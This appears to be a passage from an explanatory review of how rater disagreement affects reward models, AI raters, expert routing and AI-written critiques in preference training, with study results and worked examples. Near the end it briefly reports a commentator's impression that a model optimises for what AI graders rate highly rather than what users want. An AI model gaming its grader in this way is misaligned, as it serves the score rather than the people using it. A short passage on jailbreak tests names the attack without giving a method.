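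They tried two versions. One predicts a mean and a spread, and the other predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, which can represent two separate camps of raters. They trained both on Bai and colleagues' data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, but left out of the training data which instruction each rater had followed. With the first version, the text could explain 89 percent of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for harmlessness data alone and 53 percent for the two combined. The drop shows that the method detected the effect of the missing instruction. With the second version, however, the figures were 63, 53 and 41 percent, so the size of the estimated disagreement depends heavily on the assumed shape of the score distribution.

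They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test paired a safe response with a harmful one. A cautious developer can rank responses by a low percentile of their predicted scores instead of the mean, so that a response ranks low if even a small share of its predicted scores are very low.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
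|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Probability for each score, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Probability for each score, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Reward models that predicted a distribution did slightly worse on jailbreaks until the researchers ranked responses by the low percentile of that distribution. The test also had an unusually clear source of disagreement, since the raters were following two different instructions. Differences in taste among people following the same instruction may be much harder to detect.

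Fang and colleagues point out that comparisons also can't determine the scale of the means and spreads, because doubling them all leaves every predicted vote unchanged. In their experiments with the bell-curve model, the predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not separated quality from disagreement. They add two questions about each output on its own, asking whether it is better than a low threshold and whether it is better than a high one. If 84 percent of people put an output above a threshold of 0 and 16 percent put it above 2, its mean must be 1 and its spread 1.

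This raised RewardBench accuracy for the MultiPref model from 73.2 percent to between 78 and 82 percent. But the answers to the threshold questions came from existing reward models and AI raters, so they also gave the model information about quality that the other methods lacked. The researchers did not train an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same information, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fixing the scale.

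### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on majority labels and measured the predicted chance that the higher-scored response in each pair would win. On MultiPref, this averaged 0.80 for pairs that divided raters, 0.79 for pairs on which they agreed, and 0.66 for pairs that most raters called a tie. A language model trained on these scores would learn to favour one response in a divided pair as strongly as a response that raters agreed was better.

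The pattern was weaker on HelpSteer2 with a reward model that predicts ratings. The model's scores for the two outputs differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.22 when they diverged and 0.86 when most declared a tie.

Training on every vote, which amounts to using soft labels, made the MultiPref model less decisive in general, and the figure for agreed pairs fell to 0.67. But Zhang and colleagues report that it still treated diverging pairs much like agreed ones. This is consistent with the derivation above, which gives an even split a gap of zero only if the reward model has fitted the pair's votes perfectly. On a new pair, the model has to predict the split from the text. The diverging pairs probably contained noticeable differences in length, format or content, because the researchers had excluded pairs on which nobody had a strong preference. A reward model that has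 learned to score longer answers higher in general will give a clear gap to a pair whose answers differ noticeably in length.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models with a mean and a spread, and used ties and strength of preference. The difference between one person's scores for A and B determines the vote. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. These fixed cut-offs also set the scale of the scores, which plain comparisons can't do. The table shows the votes that two kinds of evenly split pair would produce.

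| Spread of the difference | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (little disagreement) | 0.1% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 3 (strong disagreement) | 31% | 12.5% | 13% | 12.5% | 31% |

If raters had to choose a winner, both rows would be 50 to 50.

The researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a reward model detects diverging pairs. AUROC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more likely to divide raters than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

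| Reward model | MultiPref AUROC | MultiPref accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 64.8% | 0.489 | 67.8% |
| Mean and spread, winners only | 0.549 | 53.3% | 0.573 | 57.4% |
| Mean and spread, with ties and strength | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Probability for each rating from 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 0.648 | 65.9% |

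A small score gap from a Bradley-Terry model identified disagreement slightly worse than guessing would. The best models with a spread scored about 0.16 higher. The model in the third row follows the training method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which uses only the winner of each comparison, and it did poorly on both measures. Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on collecting votes that record more than just the winner.

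An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. Given one diverging and one agreed pair, the method would rank them in the wrong order 38 percent of the time. The result also provides little evidence about the closest pairs, because the definition of a diverging pair excludes them.

### Separate scores for groups, people or viewpoints

A developer who knows who cast each vote can train one reward model on the specialists' votes and another on the newcomers' votes. The score gap between the two vaccine explanations would then be 4.5 in the first model and −4.5 in the second, instead of zero in a shared model.

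However, the groups have to match the differences in taste. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who share every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Scores for individuals avoid this problem but need many votes from each person. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a platform that collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

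Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models to match the split of human votes, without needing rater identities. If 70 percent of raters prefer A, reward models with 70 percent of the total weight should score A higher. They train the first reward model on soft labels, train the next on the remaining error, adjust the weights and repeat. Each reward model can then steer its own language model, giving several chatbots with different leanings. Many different mixtures of opinion produce the same vote shares, so the set is not unique, and a reward model in it need not correspond to any real group.

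On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to predict vote shares better than any single model that always picks one winner. This is a weak test, because a single Bradley-Terry model also predicts probabilities and would have no error if it fitted the vote shares perfectly. The case for several reward models depends on what a developer can do with them. The researchers found that the models in each set ranked responses differently, most clearly outside the Reddit summaries.

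### AI raters that predict vote shares

AI raters have the same weakness as ordinary reward models. When Zhang and colleagues asked an AI rater to compare MultiPref responses, it picked a winner in 74 percent of pairs where people's preferences diverged and 73 percent of pairs where people agreed, but in only 43 percent of pairs that most people had called a tie.

In *Judging with Confidence*, researchers trained AI raters to state the share of people who would prefer response B. When they had ten votes on a pair, they trained the AI rater to write down the observed share. When they had only one vote, they used reinforcement learning with the reward

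1 − (p − y)²

where p is the stated share and y is 1 if the voter chose B and 0 otherwise. Although y is never a fraction, the reward favours honest fractions. If a share q of voters would choose B, the expected reward is 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². Its slope is 2(q − p), so it peaks at p = q.

Both methods used about 50,000 votes. The first used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and the second used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the average squared error fell from 0.126 to 0.097 with the first method and to 0.076 with the second. The researchers attribute the second method's larger improvement to its wider range of prompts, but the training methods also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate that effect. After training with the second method, 89 percent of verdicts stayed the same when the responses swapped places, up from 73 percent.

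A squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points, compared with 35 before training. Some of the remaining error arises because ten votes give only a rough estimate of the true share. A much simpler correction, which softens or sharpens all of the untrained model's probabilities by one constant, reduced the typical miss to 29 points.

The votes came from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers told to adopt a randomly chosen persona each time. These results therefore show that an AI rater can learn the vote shares of a simulated population. On a separate test with three human votes per pair, the Gemma model matched the majority 73 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4. The researchers did not report how well the Gemma model predicted the split among the human votes.

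### Using a predicted spread

Once a developer knows that an output divides people, there are several ways to respond, and the three vaccine answers show how they differ.

If the chatbot asks users how much biology they know, it can give A to specialists and B to newcomers, and everyone gets an answer worth 8.5 points to them. Asking takes up the user's time and may lower the chatbot's scores in automatic evaluations. Zhang and colleagues found that, on ambiguous prompts, an AI rater gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked for clarification. Personalisation also gives each user an answer worth 8.5 points to them, without a question, if the developer has enough of the user's past choices.

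When the chatbot can't find out who is asking, it can show both answers and let the user pick, or it can choose one at random. Random choice between A and B averages 6.25 points, no better than always giving C, but it prevents the same group from losing every time. Halpern and colleagues suggest random choice for creative work, where variety is valuable in itself.

One way to avoid risk is to rank answers by their mean score minus one standard deviation. C then comes first, because it stays at 6.25 while A and B fall to 4. This ranking makes sense when a bad answer does more harm than a good one does good, as with jailbreaks. Used everywhere, it would favour answers that nobody dislikes, even if few people love them.

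Developers can also use a predicted spread of votes to find prompts that should be removed from a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to rank the prompts in WildBench, which is scored by an AI rater, by how divisive it predicted the responses would be. On 21 of the 50 most divisive prompts, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the AI rater preferred compliance every time. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. They did not check how often chatbots split this way on ordinary prompts, so the result doesn't show how much the ranking helped to find these cases.

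### When the disagreement is random error

Soft labels do little harm if raters share the same tastes and differ only through random error, because a 73 to 27 split still puts the better output ahead by the right amount. The harm comes from treating the 27 percent as people with a different preference. A chatbot that varied its answers to match the votes would give the worse output 27 percent of the time, although no one consistently prefers it.

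Personalisation is especially vulnerable to random error because most people supply few votes. If users compare a long answer with a short one three times and pick at random, a quarter of them will choose the same length every time, and a personal reward model could fit that pattern as if it were a firm taste.

Random error can also distort a preference for low-risk outputs. Thurstone expected impressions to fluctuate more for ambiguous material, and a demanding technical answer may get widely spread scores because it is hard to judge. If its mean is 7 and its spread is 2, its 1st percentile is about 2.3. A simpler answer with a mean of 6 and a spread of 0.5 has a 1st percentile of about 4.8, so a rule that compares 1st percentiles would choose it, even if everyone would prefer the technical answer after reading it carefully. Siththaranjan and colleagues include noisy decisions in hidden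 context, so the spread they estimate doesn't separate error from taste.

### When raters have missed a flaw

In the earlier example, where only one rater in ten notices a flaw, soft labels keep the flawed output's lead at 1.1, while a majority vote of three would raise it to about 1.7. But the reward model still learns to score the flawed output higher, and the developer has recorded a missed flaw as a legitimate difference in taste.

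An AI rater that predicted human votes perfectly would reproduce the mistake, because it would correctly predict that 75 percent of people prefer the flawed output. Accuracy on questions with right answers must therefore be tested separately. The Gemma model in *Judging with Confidence* scored 46.6 percent, slightly above Gemini 1.5 Pro, on JudgeBench, a set of comparisons in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The researchers conclude that training on vote shares did not reduce accuracy, but they did not report the model's score before training.

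Ranking outputs by a low percentile of their predicted scores can help, but only if some raters notice the flaw. If those raters would score the output very low, and the reward model learns this, the bottom 10 percent of its predicted scores will reflect their objection. Ranking by the 5th percentile would then penalise the output for the flaw, while ranking by the 16th would not.

Personalisation does the most damage. The earlier flaw pair, in which 40 percent of raters always notice the defect, scores 0.67 on Saravanan and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale of stable disagreement. Their simulations used a threshold of 0.15, so a developer following their rule would personalise. Raters who had spotted the defect would then get the sound output, and those who had missed it would get the flawed one.

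## Sending close pairs to experts and AI-assisted raters

When most raters miss a flaw, adding more raters of the same kind only makes the wrong result look more certain. An expert may do much better. In the earlier pair, five-sixths of the raters who miss the flaw prefer the flawed output's style. An expert with a 90 percent chance of noticing the flaw would choose that output only 8 percent of the time.

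Experts are scarce and slow, so developers also try to help ordinary raters notice more. They can show raters an AI model's criticisms of each output, or evidence a model has gathered. They can also let an AI rater judge the pairs on which its answers are consistent, and send only the rest to people.

### Experts and their disagreements

Hiring experts doesn't end disagreement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) looks for the reasons. Nine experts, three from language research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and market size. They later filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each dimension and the reasons for some example scores. The researchers then tried to get a small language model to predict each expert's exact scores.

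With no information about the individual experts, the model matched between 2 and 34 percent of their scores, depending on the expert. Some of that variation may come from experts' scoring habits, such as scoring everything a point lower, which would cancel out when comparing two outputs.

The questionnaires helped less than expected. When the researchers edited the model using an expert's background, adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. Lin and colleagues conclude that expert judgment is partly tacit. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. The editing method could also have lowered accuracy, since its inventors designed it to change facts in a model, not ways of judging. Even so, a developer who turns experts' criteria into a guide for ordinary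 raters should check that people who follow the guide make the same choices as the experts.

The model could predict scores more easily on dimensions that a reader can check in the proposal itself than on those that need outside knowledge or a value judgment. An expert's opinion that a product is innovative may be closer to taste than an opinion that a design won't work, which someone can test.

Even so, experts can share a sense of quality that AI raters lack. Baig, Joren and Benton built TASTE, a test of 92 comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. They estimate that an experienced safety researcher would pick the proposal other researchers prefer 77 percent of the time. AI models did so between 41 and 60 percent of the time. With so few comparisons, even the best result, from Claude Fable 5, is barely distinguishable from guessing.

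AI does much better at finding problems in a finished piece of work. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 expert reviews of 124 draft papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The expert reviews came from a service that pays reviewers well and asks them to be thorough. In one condition, Claude had only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers. In another, it had a specially written prompt and could search the web.

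GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the reviews without knowing who had written them and preferred the AI reviews by wide margins on every criterion. The AI reviews contained no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. AI models can favour text written by other AI models, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style as a check. They also asked former journal editors to judge a sample, and the editors preferred the AI reviews too.

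This is strong evidence that an expert reading alone is no longer the best available way to find flaws. It is weaker evidence about how best to choose between two outputs, because a reviewer who lists more real problems may still weigh them badly. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

### What critiques add, and their false alarms

OpenAI tested AI critiques as an aid to raters in 2022, with much weaker models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list every flaw they could find in summaries of one aspect of a longer text. Some raters worked alone, and others saw eight model-written critiques. Some summaries contained a subtle flaw that the writer had added on purpose. Raters found that flaw 27 percent of the time alone and 45 percent of the time with critiques.

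The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each objection was valid. The valid share was almost the same with help (71 percent) as without it (73 percent), but assisted raters made more objections overall. The figures imply that valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

False alarms can change which output wins, as applying these detection rates to the pair with the stylish flawed output shows. If 27 percent of raters notice the flaw, the flawed output gets 61 percent of the votes. If 45 percent notice it, the share falls to 46 percent and the sound output wins. Now suppose that 45 percent notice the flaw but 20 percent of raters also believe a false objection to the sound output. If raters who believe only the false objection choose the flawed output, and those who believe both objections split evenly, the flawed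 output's share rises to 52 percent and it wins again.

Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help raters compare two outputs. They counted a rater as correct if the rater agreed with a group of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but those written by a model brought only small gains that could have been due to chance, and the team dropped the experiment. Their standard of correctness may have hidden some of the benefit. If most of the five people had missed a flaw, a rater who noticed it with the help of a critique would have counted as wrong.

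An AI critic also can't help raters with a flaw it doesn't describe. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that the models were better at predicting whether an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw, and that this gap did not seem to shrink in larger models.

The trade-off between coverage and false alarms became clearer two years later with CriticGPT, which found errors in answers that raters had marked flawless. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented bugs and more nitpicks. Contractors did best when they edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The edited critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone and had fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own.

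McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance produces the best training data, because finding out would require a separate round of rating and training for each setting. They also warn that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. For example, if a critic flags long answers more often, every rater who uses it will be biased against them, and collecting more votes won't cancel the error.

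Newer tools still face this trade-off. CMU compared its AI reviewer of scientific papers with two others on 78 papers, using a test based on expert scientists' judgments of individual comments. Its own tool made 4.7 comments per paper, and 95.5 percent of them passed. One of the other tools made 18.6 comments per paper, and 57.6 percent passed. That tool therefore made about 11 good comments per paper, against 4.5 for CMU's, but also about eight bad ones. An expert can discard the bad ones, but a rater who lacks the knowledge to find flaws may also be unable to tell which comments are bad.

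### Routing each item by the AI's confidence

An AI rater that is better than people overall may still be worse on some items. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested whether the AI rater's confidence could identify those items. The team at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini chatbot had given to real users, and the task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and their majority verdict was the gold label.

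The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on people's demonstrations of fact-checking. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of remaining runs with that verdict became its confidence. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the AI's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

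The researchers also recruited 475 people online, who checked the same sentences without AI help. Each sentence received 5.5 usable ratings on average.

The system kept the AI's answer if the AI's confidence was above 0.62, and otherwise used the majority verdict of the people. This rule sent 280 sentences, or 15 percent of the total, to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the people 71.3 percent. The difference is about 30 sentences, enough to raise accuracy on the full set by 1.6 percentage points.

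| Method | Correct on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Routing, with people working unaided | 89.3% |
| Routing, with people using evidence gathered by the AI | 91.3% |

Routing works only if the AI is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, and if people don't fail on the same items. Both conditions held here. People were also less accurate on the sentences where the AI was unsure, but their accuracy fell less than the AI's.

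Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new data. That probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. An appendix gives the unaided majority's accuracy as 84.7 percent instead of 80.6, but the AI is more accurate than people by either figure.

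### Evidence without a verdict

The team then tested ways to help people with the sentences the AI was unsure about. One group worked unaided, and nine others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups. Jain and colleagues do not state the "about 45%" in words, but it follows from the other two figures in its row.

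| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The full output helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this harm over-reliance, meaning that raters did worse after seeing the AI's wrong answer than they would have done alone. Only the quotations helped when the AI was right without hurting when it was wrong.

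The full output probably changed the rater's job. Raters who saw only quotations still had to decide what the evidence meant, while those who saw a verdict and a chain of reasoning could just accept the argument. When the verdict was wrong, the explanation still read fluently and supported it, so raters had to make the effort to recheck it to find the error.

Raters also relied too much on the AI when a confidence score was added to its bare verdict, although the score was low for all of these sentences. Raters working alone were right on 67.3 percent of the sentences, so they would have done worse by always following the AI, which was right on 60.5 percent. A score of 60 percent can still seem like a reason to follow the AI, because it means the AI is more likely right than wrong. To use the score well, raters would have to know their own accuracy on the same sentences.

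The harm from displaying a verdict with confidence was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the lowest p-value among the displays that the paper reports as harmless was only slightly higher, just above 0.054. These results can't show that a verdict alone is safe.

Neither warnings that the AI could be wrong nor a bonus for accurate ratings prevented over-reliance. Raters who saw two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters. They had twice as much text to read as any other group, and many may have ignored it.

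The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the rates in the table held for other sentences, showing raters the full output would beat showing them the quotations once the AI was right more than 74 percent of the time. But above 76 percent, the AI alone would beat individual raters who saw the full output. Showing them the full output, including the verdict, would therefore be the best choice only between 74 and 76 percent.

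### Why the help stopped working

To reach 91.3 percent, Jain and colleagues collected new ratings from people who saw search results and quotations. These raters' majority verdict was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3 percent for the unaided majority in the first experiment.

But the new experiment was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters had practised. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this could have contributed to the result. In the next round, unaided raters from the same pool were individually right on 74.1 percent of the difficult sentences, up from 67.3 percent. Routing with their majority verdict reached 90.3 percent on the full set, and with quotations it reached 90.5 percent, a difference too small to matter. The later round had fewer ratings per sentence, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but practice could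 account for about half of the two-point gain that, in the table, seems to come from evidence.

Practised raters probably needed the quotations less because they had become better at finding and reading evidence themselves. The AI's verdict was still as unreliable on these sentences as before, but it was now influencing better raters. Showing the full output with a confidence score lowered their accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 percent. If a developer tests an aid on new raters and then uses it for a year, the aid may end up making the ratings worse, so the comparison with unaided raters has to continue.

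### From factual sentences to close pairs

In the fact-checking study, raters judged single sentences with gold labels rather than choosing between two outputs, and a careful person could in principle find the right answer for nearly every sentence. The AI's confidence may work differently on close pairs, because it measures only how often the AI repeats its own answer.

The table applies the study's method, with 33 runs and a threshold of 0.62, to four invented pairs. It assumes that the runs are independent.

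| Pair | How often the AI picks its usual choice | Who normally decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good outputs | 50% | People, about five times in six | People choose at random |
| The two vaccine answers, with an AI that has the specialists' weights | 99% | The AI | The newcomers' preference disappears |
| A flaw that the AI notices in 10% of runs, in an output with better style | 75% | The AI | The flawed output wins |
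| The same flaw, noticed in 40% of runs | 50% | People, about five times in six | The sound output wins if enough people notice the flaw |

Routing helps in the last case, where the AI partly detects a problem and people can settle it. In the first case, it sends people pairs that don't need them. In the middle two, it leaves the AI to judge pairs on which its ratings are consistent but shouldn't be final. A developer can catch some of these pairs by also sending people a random sample of high-confidence pairs. In the third case, those people would need enough time or expertise to notice the flaw.

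### AI raters have priorities of their own

The second row applies only if an AI rater can have something like a stable taste, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeProfile* that AI raters do. They asked 21 AI raters to compare 50,013 pairs of responses, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and detail. To estimate how much weight each rater gives each attribute, they used the same kind of model as the earlier one with specialists and newcomers.

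Each AI rater's weights were steady, with reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when the researchers fitted them on separate halves of the data. The average correlation between different AI raters' weights was only 0.61. One Gemma model, for example, gave empathy more weight than correctness.

AI raters agreed far more about the attributes than about the winner. On a pair of home-workout plans, 19 of them split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful. Across the collection, when two AI raters chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 percent of attribute comparisons. That figure somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes comparisons where either rater changed its answer when the responses swapped places. Seven people who judged 21 disputed pairs also agreed more about the attributes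 (92.8 percent) than about the winner (57.6 percent).

Different priorities don't explain all the disagreement between AI raters. When two AI raters agreed on every attribute they had both judged clearly, they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent over the whole collection. The two sets of pairs differ, but the gap suggests that AI raters also disagree because they see different things in the responses. Among AI raters that chose different winners, agreement was lowest on questions where a missed flaw would show, at 64.2 percent on which response was more factually accurate and 66.0 percent on which final answer was more correct. These aren't matters of taste, so when two AI raters give opposite answers, at least one is wrong.

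Developers can adjust an AI rater's priorities. Cao and colleagues kept the attribute judgments, learned new weights from labelled pairs, and raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5 to 72.0 percent. Someone still has to supply the labels, and the new weights will reflect that person's taste. Reweighting also can't fix a wrong judgment about which answer is correct.

Language models also tend to rate their own writing and judgments above those of other models. Real differences in quality may explain part of this, but models still favour their own judgments, and those of models from the same family, after researchers account for quality.

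This self-preference mostly cancels out when both outputs in a pair come from the same model, as they usually do in training data. It matters when a developer compares a new model's outputs with those of a competitor's model or a person.

A model trained on an AI rater's choices will learn that rater's preferences. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user wanted. This is an impression from use, not an experiment, but selection by an AI rater would produce this result if the rater's priorities differed from the user's.

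### When the cause is taste

Suppose a developer sees raters split evenly on the two vaccine answers, concludes that ordinary raters are missing something, and sends the pair to biologists. Because the biologists are specialists, nearly all of them choose the deeper answer, and agreement between raters rises from 50 to 98 percent. Despite the higher agreement, a chatbot that then always gives the deeper answer gives newcomers an answer worth 4 points to them instead of one worth 8.5.

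An AI rater can replace people's preferences with its own in the same way, and at much larger scale. AI raters' scores correlated only weakly with people's average ratings of the open-ended answers that Jiang and colleagues collected. A panel of several AI raters gives some protection because their priorities differ, but the panel's mix of priorities may not match that of users.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a statistical test for deciding whether an AI rater can replace human raters. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. It checks whether the AI's labels are as good as those of a randomly chosen person, for instance whether they are as close to the majority. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed, though with six models and four ways of prompting them, each dataset offered many chances to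 pass.

Testing an AI rater against the majority works well when people disagree because of random error, but less well when the cause is taste or a missed flaw. When people disagree because of taste, an AI rater that always sides with the larger group will score better than most people, and the smaller group's votes will be lost. For subjective tasks, Calderon and colleagues propose a variant of the test that respects minority opinions. If most people have missed a flaw, an AI rater that notices it will score worse than one that doesn't.

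Developers can avoid much of this damage by telling raters what the expert or AI found instead of which answer it chose. If a biologist prefers the deeper answer because the plainer one gives a wrong date for a vaccine's approval, the developer can show the original raters the correct date. Newcomers who missed the mistake and care about it will switch. If the biologist says only that the plainer answer is shallow, newcomers will probably keep their choice, and the developer will learn that the split is a matter of taste. This approach worked best in the fact-checking study, where people saw quotations and drew their own conclusions. The people in that study had no personal preferences at stake, though, so its value for pairs that divide raters by taste is still a guess.

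### When there is nothing to find

Sending experts two equally good outputs wastes their time. If reviewing an answer properly takes 50 minutes, as it did for the contractors who looked for bugs in ChatGPT's code, then 300 true ties in a batch of 1,000 close pairs will take 250 hours. The experts will still disagree about half the time, unless they share a habit that leads them to the same choice for reasons unrelated to quality.

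A critic can make ratings worse by giving raters a reason to choose between equally good answers. Saunders and colleagues' model had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, although a separate score could indicate that none was needed. If raters see such critiques for two equally good answers, they will prefer the one with the less convincing objection. This adds only random error if the objections don't favour any kind of answer. If the critic raises more objections to longer answers, or to answers unlike its own, the reward model will learn to penalise those answers.

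Experts can still be useful when one output is slightly better and ordinary raters make only random errors, but more cheap votes may work just as well. In Thurstone's model, if the gap in quality is half the standard deviation of an ordinary rater's impressions, it takes about 35 votes for a majority to be right 95 percent of the time. If experts' impressions fluctuate half as much, the same gap is a full standard deviation for them, and 9 votes are enough. Experts are then better value only if each of their votes costs less than about four times as much as an ordinary one.
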